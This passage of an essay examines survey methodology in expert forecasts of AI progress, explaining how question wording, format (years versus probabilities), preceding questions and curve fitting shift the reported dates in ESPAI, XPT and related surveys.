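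Respondents to the task question may have misjudged their question too. A chart of the 2023 results shows later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, although a machine that does every task better than people would presumably be better at surgery and AI research. A looser notion of "task" could reconcile those forecasts, but not the forecast for a milestone that the survey itself presents as a task. VentureBeat reports that respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, three years longer than they expected it to need for every human task.

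Three years is a small difference, and different people answered the two questions. A machine could also outdo every living mathematician and still need time to solve a problem that none of them had solved. Still, we would expect this order if people asked about "every task" pictured a typical task and gave too little weight to the word "every". People make the same error in Kahneman and colleagues' example of Linda the bank teller.

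The 2016 round has a wider discrepancy. Respondents with first degrees from Asia gave even odds of HLMI within 30 years, but put the automation of AI research at 109 years. That is even slightly later than the 104 years they gave for the automation of all occupations, though this last difference may be noise, because the occupation question drew only 97 answers across all regions.

### What the occupation group read first

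The task question, unlike the occupation question, also included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People answering about occupations could therefore allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on research, all of which would make their forecast dates later.

The missing instruction would lower the answers about occupations, so it probably explains part of the gap, but not most of it. Suppose a respondent gives a 30 per cent chance of HLMI within 20 years if science continues undisrupted. The chance she gives for all occupations, with no such assumption, must be at least 30 per cent multiplied by the chance that science does continue. For her answer to be as low as 2 per cent, the median, she would have to think a major disruption within 20 years was about 93 per cent likely. With the mean answers, 35 and 12 per cent, she would still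 have to think it was about 65 per cent likely. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but it's hard to believe that most of them are.

The questions that came just before are a more plausible explanation. Before respondents estimated when all occupations would be automated, they did the same for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then had to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that as well. The largest group of suggestions was in computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39.

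Support theory suggests why such a list could lower a probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed it in 1994. In their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, as against an alternative B, is:

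P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

People usually judge an event more likely when its description is broken into particular cases, because they think of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked. For example, people's separate estimates of the chances of death from heart disease, from cancer and from other natural causes add up to more than other people's estimates of the chance of death from "natural causes".

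In the occupation question, A is the possibility that machines can do every job by some year, and B is the possibility that there is at least one job they still can't do. The earlier questions provide examples of B, including one that the respondent has just chosen for its difficulty. These examples raise s(B) without changing s(A), so the probability of A falls. Respondents asked about tasks have only a vague idea of B as "something machines still can't do".

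The theory therefore predicts the direction of the gap, which few of the other explanations do. The size of the gap is harder to explain. A 30 per cent chance means that the ratio of support for A to support for B is 3 to 7, while a 2 per cent chance means that it is 1 to 49. Thinking about five jobs would therefore have to increase B's support relative to A's by a factor of 21. For the mean answers, the factor is a little under four, which is easier to accept.

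Respondents may also have added to the effect simply by keeping their answers consistent. Someone who has just written that the last job will take 80 years would contradict themselves by writing 60 for all jobs on the next line. The two answers do seem to move together. Among people who gave years for set probabilities, the typical date for all occupations moved 38 years closer between 2022 and 2023, and the date for the last occupation moved 32 years closer, compared with 12 for all tasks. The two larger figures have wide margins of error, but they suggest that many respondents based their date for all occupations on the last job they had named.

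If so, the later date may be the more carefully considered one. All occupations are automated only when the hardest one is, and the questionnaire had made these respondents think about that one. But they could also have given it too much attention or chosen the wrong occupation as the hardest. Either way, they constructed their answer from what the questionnaire had them consider, as expected under Zaller and Feldman's account of constructed judgments.

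### Whether feelings predict the gap

On the simplest attitude account, the answers express a general feeling about AI. Both questions are about machines overtaking people at everything, so two random groups of researchers should have given similar dates, just as shoppers near Atlanta offered similar sums to save 2,000 birds and 200,000.

The attitude account can explain a gap between the two dates only by assuming that the two questions arouse different feelings. That is plausible, since "machine intelligence" sounds like an achievement and "full automation of labor" sounds like mass unemployment. But the assumption doesn't settle which date should be later. People might give a later date for an unwelcome event because they hope it won't happen, or an earlier date because it frightens them, so an attitude theorist could have explained a gap in either direction.

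One version of the attitude explanation, that respondents predict later dates for job losses because they dislike them, fits poorly with the dates for single occupations. In 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and work in retail by 2031, but not to work as surgeons until 2053. A dislike of unemployment should have pushed back the first two dates at least as much as the third.

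Pride is a better explanation. In 2016, AI researchers expected their own job to be automated very late, in 80 to 124 years depending on where they had studied, and in 2023 computing and mathematics topped the list of occupations expected to be automated last. Researchers may like to think their work is especially hard to replace. But they also know its difficulties in detail, while a truck driver's work may look simple to an outsider. Support theory would predict the same pattern without any pride, and the survey has no question that could distinguish the two explanations.

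### An estimate from respondents' own fields

ESPAI also estimated a date by a third method, which did not ask respondents to predict one. Respondents named the area of AI in which they had worked longest and said how long they had worked in it. They then estimated what fraction of the distance between the area's state when they started and human-level performance it had covered since. The analysts assumed that progress would continue at the same pace. If a researcher had worked in an area for five years (the median) and thought it had covered a fifth of the distance, the rest would take another 20 years.

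Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years. That is close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about all tasks, and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The projection is probably too long for the fields concerned, because 60 per cent of respondents said their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17 per cent said the first half.

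The projection gives the year in which the median field reaches human level, whereas both milestones depend on the slowest field, so the projection does not by itself favor the earlier date. If half the fields reach human level within 19 years and a few take a century, the projection and the occupation date could both be right. Also, not all fields correspond to tasks that people do. Speech recognition does, but others, such as reinforcement learning, are methods that may turn out to be unnecessary. Grace and colleagues say that no particular share of fields at human level would amount to HLMI.

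The projection is more useful as a check on where the numbers come from. Respondents who thought about their own careers, without having to picture a world without human work, gave answers that imply a timeline of decades rather than a century. Those answers are also impressions, because there is no agreed way to measure a fifth of the distance to human level.

### What people have made of the gap

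Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites the gap between ESPAI's dates for tasks and occupations in a dispute over how LEAP worded a question about scenarios for 2030. Yarrow argues that nobody can tell from the answers to one version of a question whether its wording has biased them, just as nobody can judge a drug from a trial without a control group. Had ESPAI asked only about tasks, its organisers would have had no reason to suspect that a question about occupations would give such different dates.

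This is a sound argument for testing several wordings, but Yarrow overstates it by attributing the 69-year gap to "essentially just" changing one word. The questions also differed in the missing instruction and the five questions about particular jobs, and either could matter more than the word.

Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied in a personal capacity that "tasks = occupations is reasonably disputed", but accepted that framing could also have affected the answers. Yarrow agreed that the distinction makes sense once one thinks about it, but pointed out that it had surprised even the survey's authors. Murphy's point supports reading the answers as beliefs only if respondents had this distinction in mind when they answered, and ESPAI did not ask whether they did.

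Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions with equal weight, and the combined curve reaches 50 per cent in 2073. He worried that separate results let people choose the one that suits them, and early citations support this concern. Of seven papers that cited the 2023 results and gave at least one of the two dates, six gave only the date for tasks and the seventh gave both.

Pooling the answers to the questions about all tasks and all occupations gives a date of 2073. This is a reasonable compromise between two flawed measurements if both questions describe the same event. If they describe different events, 2073 is not an estimate of when either will happen. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote that "purists" might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

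### An experiment to separate the explanations

ESPAI's two blocks of questions differ in the milestone, the instruction and the questions that come first. A split-sample test could vary these separately. Half the respondents would answer about tasks and half about occupations. Within each half, only some would see the instruction about undisrupted science. Only some, whether or not they saw that instruction, would first give dates for a few hard tasks or jobs, depending on their half, and name the hardest they could think of. Combining the three differences gives eight groups. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 answers to the two questions, enough for 311 in each group, which is more than answered the occupation question in 2022.

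After giving a date, each respondent would say whether a machine that could do every task could also do every job. This question has to come last so that it doesn't suggest an answer to the question about the date.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The instruction about undisrupted science | The gap shrinks when both groups see it or neither does |
| The preceding questions about hard cases | The gap shrinks when nobody sees them, and task dates become later when the task group does |
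| Different readings of "occupation" | The gap remains mainly among people who say a job is more than its tasks |
| The wording alone | The gap remains even among people who say the two milestones are the same |

Several of these could be true at once, and the design would show how many years each contributes. It would not isolate the effect of feelings, because the word "occupation" might make respondents think of both harder work and lost jobs.

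Grace and colleagues cite no such experiment where they discuss the gap. Murphy wrote in 2025 that LEAP was including tests of framing and would publish more about them, but did not say whether any would compare tasks with occupations. Researchers could learn a good deal by adding one group to ESPAI that answers the occupation question without the five questions about particular jobs.

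## Asking for a year against asking for a probability

ESPAI has already run a large experiment on the format of its questions. In every published round, the organisers randomly assigned each respondent either to give years for fixed probabilities or to give probabilities for fixed years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so a person with a settled curve should give matching answers in either format.

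The medians of two random groups should agree in the same way. If half of a group think the chance will reach 50 per cent within 20 years, then half must put the chance within 20 years at 50 per cent or more. So if one group's median year is 20 years away, the other group's median probability for 20 years should be 50 per cent, apart from chance differences between the groups.

### Twice as far away

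The two formats produced different forecasts for the task question in 2023. The averaged curve reached 50 per cent after 17 years, in 2040, for the 875 people who gave years, and after 34 years, in 2057, for the 837 who gave probabilities. The usual figure of 2047 falls between these dates because Grace and colleagues combine both groups. The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

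The difference appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The first group's median answer for when the probability would reach 50 per cent was 20 years. The second group's median probability was 30 per cent at 20 years and reached 50 per cent only at 40 years.

In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the fixed-years format also gave later forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers for both formats, and in several cases the same number of years appears in both.

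| Milestone (2016) | Years ahead | Chance, from people who gave years | Chance, from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| All tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| All occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% |

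People asked for a year and people asked for a probability agreed only about truck drivers at the ten-year mark. In every other comparison, those who gave probabilities were more doubtful. Some of the groups were small, particularly those asked about all occupations.

The published paper on the 2016 round includes a statistical analysis of the difference in an appendix, although Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that no such analysis supported it. After allowing for region, seniority, gender and citations, Grace and colleagues found that people who gave years had median forecasts about 29 per cent shorter than people who gave probabilities. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to about half, so the 2016 round alone would not establish that the difference is real, but three rounds showed a difference in the same direction, which makes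 chance an unlikely explanation.

### What the difference amounts to

Sources differ on which years the task question offered. The paper on the 2016 round lists 10, 25 and 50, while the main text of the 2023 paper gives them as usually 10, 20 and 50. The 2022 form published by AI Impacts (2022) has 10, 20 and 40 for this question. According to an appendix to the 2023 paper, the 40 began as a mistake, which the organisers kept so that the rounds would remain comparable.

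Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If it has a 50% chance of arriving within m years, its chance of arriving within t years is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

| | Chance each year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds after 17 years | 4% | 33% | 56% | 80% | 87% |
| Even odds after 34 years | 2% | 18% | 33% | 56% | 64% |
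| Median probabilities given in 2023 | | 10% | 30% | 50% | not asked |

Under this assumption, changing the question format halves the yearly chance. Depending on the format, a government planning for the next 20 years would hear either that the milestone is more likely than not to arrive in that time or that it has a one-in-three chance of doing so.

Respondents gave probabilities close to those in the second row, except at ten years, where theirs were lower. They evidently thought the chance would start low rather than stay constant.

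### Whether the offered years pulled the answers

Anchoring is an obvious possible explanation, because only one group saw any years. Those respondents might have taken 10, 20 and 50 years as a hint about when such things happen. But the organisers offered the same years for truck drivers and for AI researchers, so anchoring should have drawn all forecasts towards the same few decades, making them later for near milestones and earlier for distant ones.

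Forecasts for distant milestones were also later when people were asked for a probability. People who chose their own years gave a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be automated within 50 years, while those given a range of years ending at 50 put the chance at only 10 per cent. Anchoring may have affected some answers, but it cannot explain the general pattern.

A better test would vary the numbers that the survey offers. Economists have done this in surveys of expected inflation by shifting or compressing the ranges to which people assigned probabilities. *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances* (2024) reanalyzes one such experiment and reports that the answers became more spread out when the shifted ranges cut off part of the scale while inflation was surging. ESPAI has not randomly varied its years in this way.

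The choice of years could also matter by dividing up the future. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each of the possibilities on offer. They suggest that people begin with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a mixture. With n possibilities, and a weight w between 0 and 1 on the person's actual evidence, it can be written as:

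judged chance = w × (chance supported by the evidence) + (1 − w) × 1/n

A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected.

The task question asks about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which divides the future into four periods. Giving each period an equal probability produces cumulative probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Linear interpolation between the median answers of the people who gave years produces about 23, 50 and 77 per cent. If the group asked for probabilities had held the same views, a bias towards equal probabilities would barely have changed its answers. That group answered 10, 30 and 50 per cent. If its members expected later dates and had this bias, the bias narrowed the gap between the two formats.

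In 1999 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described another habit: people who say "fifty-fifty" often mean that they have no idea, not that two outcomes are equally likely. Respondents can't do this in the fixed-probabilities format, because the 50 per cent is already printed on the form. In the fixed-years format, extra answers of 50 per cent would pull high probabilities down and low ones up. That fits surgeons at 50 years, where the probability fell from 90 per cent to 50. It doesn't fit AI researchers at 50 years, where it fell from 50 per cent to 10, or surgeons at ten years, where it fell from 10 per cent to 5. Some respondents may well have answered this way, since medians can hide a cluster of fifties, but they did not produce the gap between the formats.

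### Misread questions and missing answers

Some respondents misunderstood the fixed-years format. In 2023, the analysts discarded 555 sets of answers, about 3 per cent of the total, because the probabilities fell for later years. A person might write 60, 30 and 10 per cent if she thought she had to divide 100 per cent among three periods. Someone who makes the same mistake but expects a later date might write 10, 30 and 60. Because those numbers rise, the analysts could keep them and read the second as a 30 per cent chance within 20 years, when she meant 40.

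This mistake makes the format's forecasts look too late, because the analysts remove many of the people who expect an early date and understate the probabilities of those who expect a later one. It is a promising explanation for part of the gap. But it would be surprising if enough people made the mistake to double the median, and it explains little about the milestones for which the typical answers were 0, 1 and 10 per cent.

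The fixed-probabilities format is also flawed, because it has respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach 90 per cent, which assumes that it will. ESPAI respondents could type "never", and the analysts recorded this as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's tables, the mean answer for a 90 per cent chance of automating all tasks is 457,000 years, roughly what four such entries among 875 people would produce. When Müller and Bostrom offered a box marked "never", 16.5 per cent ticked it for the 90 per cent question. The milestones and respondents differed, but people seem much more willing to answer "never" when the form lists it as an option.

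This could make the dates in the later part of the curve too early. It does less to explain the even-odds year, because only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents ticked the box when asked for that year.

### Feelings or unpractised probability

Both groups may start from the present and stop adjusting too soon. This would fit nearly every row of the 2016 table, though ESPAI has not tested it. A person asked for the year of even odds would count forward from today until a date seems far enough away, and so give a year that is too early. A person asked for the chance within 20 years would start from zero, because the milestone has not arrived, and raise the probability until it seems high enough, and so give a probability that is too low.

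In this account, respondents are trying to estimate a quantity without a practised method, much like the museum visitors who guessed the height of a redwood. The account doesn't require them to have any feeling about AI.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern among non-experts, who answered trial versions of the questions on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. AI Impacts had not seen the pattern outside its own work, but the paper on the 2016 round cites two earlier forecasting studies that found differences between the formats.

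The attitude reading is consistent with the gap but doesn't predict it. Because the organisers assigned formats at random, both groups should have had similar feelings about AI. In Kahneman and colleagues' equation, the difference would have to come from S, the part of an answer specific to the question. The theory predicts more extreme answers on a scale without an upper limit, and some people who were asked for a number of years did give enormous ones. But that group's typical answers were earlier than the other group's, and feelings about AI don't explain why.

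The order of the milestones is more suggestive. In 2016, the median years for a 50% chance put truck driver first, followed by retail salesperson, surgeon, all tasks, AI researcher, all occupations and the last occupation to be automated. The median chances within 20 years give the same order. The museum study found a similar pattern in dollar offers and ratings of public problems. But anyone with sincere views about which jobs are harder to automate would also rank them the same way in both formats. The agreement shows that respondents had some stable sense of difficulty, even if they couldn't consistently translate it into years.

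Someone who thinks the surveys measure beliefs could say that the beliefs are real but vague. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance could reasonably be said to reach 50% at any point between 17 and 34 years from now. She gives the earliest year she can defend when asked for a year, and the lowest probability she can defend when asked for a probability. Vagueness alone would scatter answers in both directions, so the defender must also explain why each format elicits answers from a different end of the range. The defender also concedes most of what matters to a reader of the survey, because the question's wording would then determine where the date falls within a 17-year range.

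### A survey where the formats seemed to agree

A survey of opinions about conscious machines gives a different result. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, questioned 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from a point of view of its own. Respondents received one of two formats, and these are the median answers:

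| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system already existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years at which the curves reached 50% probability. They found no significant difference between the two question formats (p = 0.88), or between researchers and the public.

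So the ESPAI gap does not generalize to every survey. The surveys differ in several ways that might matter. Dreksler and colleagues asked about calendar years instead of numbers of years from now, and they included the present, which may have made people think about how far AI had already come. They also left 66 years between their last two dates. A respondent who gave 25 per cent for 2034 and 70 per cent for 2100 could have reached 50 per cent in 2050 or 2070, so the estimated year depends heavily on the curve the analysts choose.

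The two formats agree less well late in the century. Researchers asked for a year typically gave 2100 for a 90 per cent chance, while those asked for a probability put the chance by then at 70 per cent. Among the public, people asked for a year gave 2075 for a 90 per cent chance, while those asked for a probability put it at only 60 per cent by 2100. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people asked for a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early.

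The median member of the public put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 25 per cent. Anyone who believes that must put the chance that it ever will at no more than 75 per cent. If the people who gave years were typical in this respect, about half of them named a year for a 90 per cent chance that, on their own view, would never come. They had no belief about that year to report, but they need not have been expressing a feeling either, since the form had no correct answer for them to give.

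### Which format to trust

Evidence from other kinds of forecasting slightly favours asking for values at fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, surveyed 1,147 people repeatedly, asking them to forecast quantities such as the value of the dollar in roubles on a given day. Everyone used both formats, giving values for fixed probabilities in one and dividing 100 per cent among fixed ranges in the other.

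People's accuracy in the first survey was more strongly correlated with their accuracy in the fifth when they gave values (0.58) than when they gave probabilities (0.26). But signs of confusion were also more common when people gave values, and some listed them in an impossible order. Part of the advantage of asking for values may come from the scoring, because in simulations the scores for probabilities separated good forecasters from bad ones less clearly.

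A format that identifies good forecasters more reliably does not necessarily give a more accurate average date, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) mentions a comparison with 345 historical data points in which fixed ranges fitted better, contrary to an earlier study, and finds no conclusive evidence that either format is more accurate. The ESPAI team had no good reason to prefer either format, so it averaged the results from both.

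Whether a survey asks for a year or a probability affects how its results compare with those of other surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, as did Gruetzemacher and colleagues for their main forecasts. If ESPAI had asked only for years in 2023, its date for all tasks would have been 2040.

### From three points to a headline date

The analysts need a curve for each person partly because they have to combine the two formats. Some people give the year by which they think the chance reaches 50 per cent, while others give the probability within 20 years, and these numbers cannot be averaged directly. Once each person has a complete curve, the analysts can read a probability for any year from it and average those probabilities.

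They choose each person's gamma curve by least squares. If she gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, they look for the curve G that makes this sum as small as possible:

[p₁ − G(t₁)]² + [p₂ − G(t₂)]² + [p₃ − G(t₃)]²

*Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a dissertation on forecasts of when events will happen, gives some support for the choice of a gamma curve. It found that gamma curves fit people's judgments more closely than exponential curves, which assume a constant chance, as in the illustration above. But least squares treats a five-point miss near 50 per cent the same as one near 99 per cent, where it can turn a small doubt into almost none. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent put the chance within 150 years at 90 per cent, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. He judges that more than 15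 per cent of the fits are extremely poor.

He tried a different measure of error, several other families of curves, and curves that pass exactly through all three points. None of these changes had much effect on the combined date, although bad fits do distort individual answers.

How people's answers are combined matters more. A few very late forecasts affect an average of probabilities, which is what gets published, less than they would affect an average of years. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the median forecast was 50 years until an even chance that AI could do 99 per cent of human tasks, while the mean was 78 years. But averaging probabilities hardly distinguishes a small chance from a tiny one. The average of 10 and 1 per cent is 5.5 per cent, and replacing the 1 with 0.1 lowers it only to about 5.

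Adamczewski instead took the median probability across everyone's curves for each year. The last row of the table shows the result for the answers he pooled about tasks and occupations.

| Answers and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, average of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

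His recalculation puts even odds for all occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. In the last column, the 80 per cent date for tasks comes out seven years earlier, even though adding the much later answers about occupations should have delayed it. The change from average to median causes this. A minority who think automation will take many centuries can keep the average below 80 per cent for a very long time, whereas the median passes 80 per cent as soon as half the curves do.

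Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he chose it for convenience, because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. Anyone who cites 2103 as the date by which experts consider automation 80 per cent likely is relying on that choice.

He is much more confident about showing how far respondents disagree. The middle half of the pooled curves range from a 1 to a 60 per cent chance for 2048, and from 25 to 100 per cent for 2103. He acknowledges that some of this spread arises because the curves come from two questions and two formats, not because people disagree. He adds that anyone who objects to his pooling of tasks and occupations should also object to the pooling of formats, which is already part of the published estimate of 2047.

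## Whether forecasts grow with the length of time asked about

A forecasting study resembles the seabird study but varies the number of months instead of the number of birds. While Syria was sliding into civil war, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, working with Kahneman, asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall. They asked one random group about the next three months and another about the next six.

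### Three months or six

Kahneman predicted that the length of the period would not affect people's forecasts. He expected people to weigh signs of collapse, such as defections from the army, against the regime's strengths, such as powerful regional allies. If the two sides felt about equal, people would give a probability near 50 per cent, without considering how long the regime had to survive.

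Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report the results in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). The last column of the table adds a benchmark.

| | Within three months | Within six months | Six months, if the chance stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The benchmark assumes that the regime faces the same chance of falling in every month it is still in power. If p is the chance that it falls within three months, it survives three months with probability 1 − p and six months with probability (1 − p)². The chance that it falls within six months is therefore:

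F(6) = 1 − (1 − p)²

The superforecasters came close to this. Their answers imply that a regime would have a 15 per cent chance of falling in the first three months and, if it survived, an 11 per cent chance of falling in the next three. The ordinary forecasters' answers imply that the chance would drop from 40 per cent to less than 2 per cent.

Probability theory requires only that the six-month figure be no lower than the three-month one, and both groups met that requirement. A constant chance of collapse is the wrong assumption when the danger is concentrated early, as in a battle for the capital, or when surviving for a while shows that a regime is stronger than it looked. Someone who saw a 40 per cent chance of collapse within weeks, but otherwise expected Assad to last for years, could consistently answer 40 for three months and 41 for six. This is unlikely to have been the typical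 view. The regime lasted until December 2024, so the lower forecasts were closer for both periods.

The Syria question is also an extreme case. On the other questions Mellers and colleagues tested, ordinary forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but the increase was too small.

The superforecasters were the top performers each year in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, and the researchers put them in elite teams, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues. In a 2015 class published by Edge, a website for conversations among scientists, Tetlock said that learning to notice this kind of error is an important part of forecasters' training. (He gave the periods there as six and twelve months.) AI researchers usually have no such training,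 so they may be more like the ordinary forecasters.

The ordinary forecasters' answers about Syria are poor evidence of either a settled probability or an attitude. In Kahneman's explanation, people judge whether the regime will fall by weighing defections against allies, and they ignore the length of time asked about. They construct this judgment from considerations that come to mind, and need not turn a feeling about Assad into a number.

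### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI at three time horizons in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the 2012–13 survey with Müller, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

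| | Number of forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The expert medians come from at most fifteen people, including specialists in nuclear and biological risks, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians a lot. The forecasts also closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of forecasters it reviewed has shortened its estimates in recent years. The probabilities are therefore out of date, but how they rise with the length of time asked about is still of interest.

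The superforecasters' forecasts rise faster than they would if the yearly chance were constant. With a constant chance, their 20.5 per cent by 2050 would imply about 6 per cent by 2030 and 47 per cent by 2100. Their actual answers imply a yearly chance of roughly 0.1 per cent until 2030, 1.1 per cent from then until 2050 and 2.3 per cent after that. A rising chance is reasonable for a technology that builds on earlier progress, whereas a regime could fall at any time.

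But the same forecasters could answer for all three years, so the increase comes from comparing each person's own answers. Anyone who knows that the probability cannot fall for later years can write a small number, then a medium one, then a large one. Answers of 1, 20 and 75 per cent and answers of 10, 60 and 95 per cent both look consistent, although they differ widely about 2050, and either forecaster might have chosen the starting number arbitrarily. This is the same coherent arbitrariness that people show when they value goods, applied to forecasts for different years.

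ESPAI's fixed-years answers have the same limitation, and it is worse because the analysts discard any answers in which the chance falls over time. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the implied chance also cannot fall if a panelist lists her years in order.

Another part of ESPAI asked what would happen after machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues report a median chance of 20 per cent that technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years, and 80 per cent within thirty. A constant yearly chance that gives 20 per cent over two years would give 96 per cent over thirty. The lower figure of 80 per cent makes sense if the acceleration would probably start early or not at all. The medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Researchers may hold a stable view, but 20 and 80 are also obvious numbers to write for "probably not yet" and "probably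 by then".

### A longer deadline with a lower probability

Even people who answer about several horizons don't always answer consistently. After the tournament, XPT participants filled in a follow-up survey, this time without teamwork or rewards for accuracy. It asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as any scenario in which the world economy in some year is more than 15 per cent larger than in any earlier full year. It also asked, without mentioning AI, whether growth would exceed that threshold by 2100.

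By the survey's own definition, these questions describe the same event, but one allows thirty more years. The superforecasters' median was 3.8 per cent by 2070 but 3 per cent by 2100. Between the same two dates, the median fell from 16 to 10 per cent among all experts and from 15 to 5 per cent among the AI experts. Hadshar lists 78 superforecasters and 58 experts, including 23 AI experts, for both questions. If the same people answered both, at least some of them must have given the later deadline a lower probability, which contradicts the definition. The medians don't show how many did.

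Respondents had probably stopped thinking about the definition. The term "transformative AI" brings to mind recent progress and machines doing research, while a question about growth brings to mind economic history, in which the world economy has never grown nearly that fast. Zaller and Feldman's account predicts that different considerations will produce different numbers. An attitude theorist could reply that the word "AI" aroused a feeling that the growth figure did not. The survey can't show which explanation is right, but the superforecasters' small drop suggests that people with more practice at forecasting are less affected by the label.

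The form of the question also affected the answers. About 26 per cent of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50 per cent, but about 38 per cent agreed with the statement that AGI "will arise within the next 50 years". Among the experts, the figures were 36 and 61 per cent. The statement allowed two more years, far too few to explain the gap. People often express attitudes by agreeing with statements, and they may agree with one because it sounds sensible, without working out what probability that implies.

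### Extinction, with and without a time limit

No survey appears to have given separate random groups of AI researchers different deadlines for the same arrival milestone. The closest is the 2023 ESPAI, in which Grace and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The last column, from the 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues, shows how many participants put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

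| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The time limit did not change the median, but the median can miss some changes. If many people write 5 per cent, others can lower their answers without moving it. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the time limit, which could be due to chance, since the margin of error calculated from the reported spread of answers is about 2.1 points. The share of people who gave at least 10 per cent fell by 6 points, which is less likely to be due to chance.

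Sincere answers to the two versions need not differ much, even though this result looks like the flat offers in the bird study. The constant-chance benchmark can't be used when there is no time limit, because any constant chance above zero eventually adds up to certainty. Someone who expects machines to master every task by the middle of the century, and the danger to come soon after, would put most of the risk in the next 100 years and could sincerely give almost the same answer to both versions. A limit of ten or twenty years would be a much better test.

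### More ways to happen

The number of ways an event could happen is a second kind of scope. In the class published by Edge, Tetlock described two questions about the next thirty years. The first is about the chance of a flood that kills at least 1,000 people in North America, and the second is about the chance that an earthquake will make a dam collapse and cause such a flood. Every flood that fits the second description also fits the first, so it would be odd to judge the second more likely. But the collapsing dam makes a better story, and Tetlock says people confuse a good story with a likely one. He sees the same mistake in the flat answers about Assad and the flat offers for birds.

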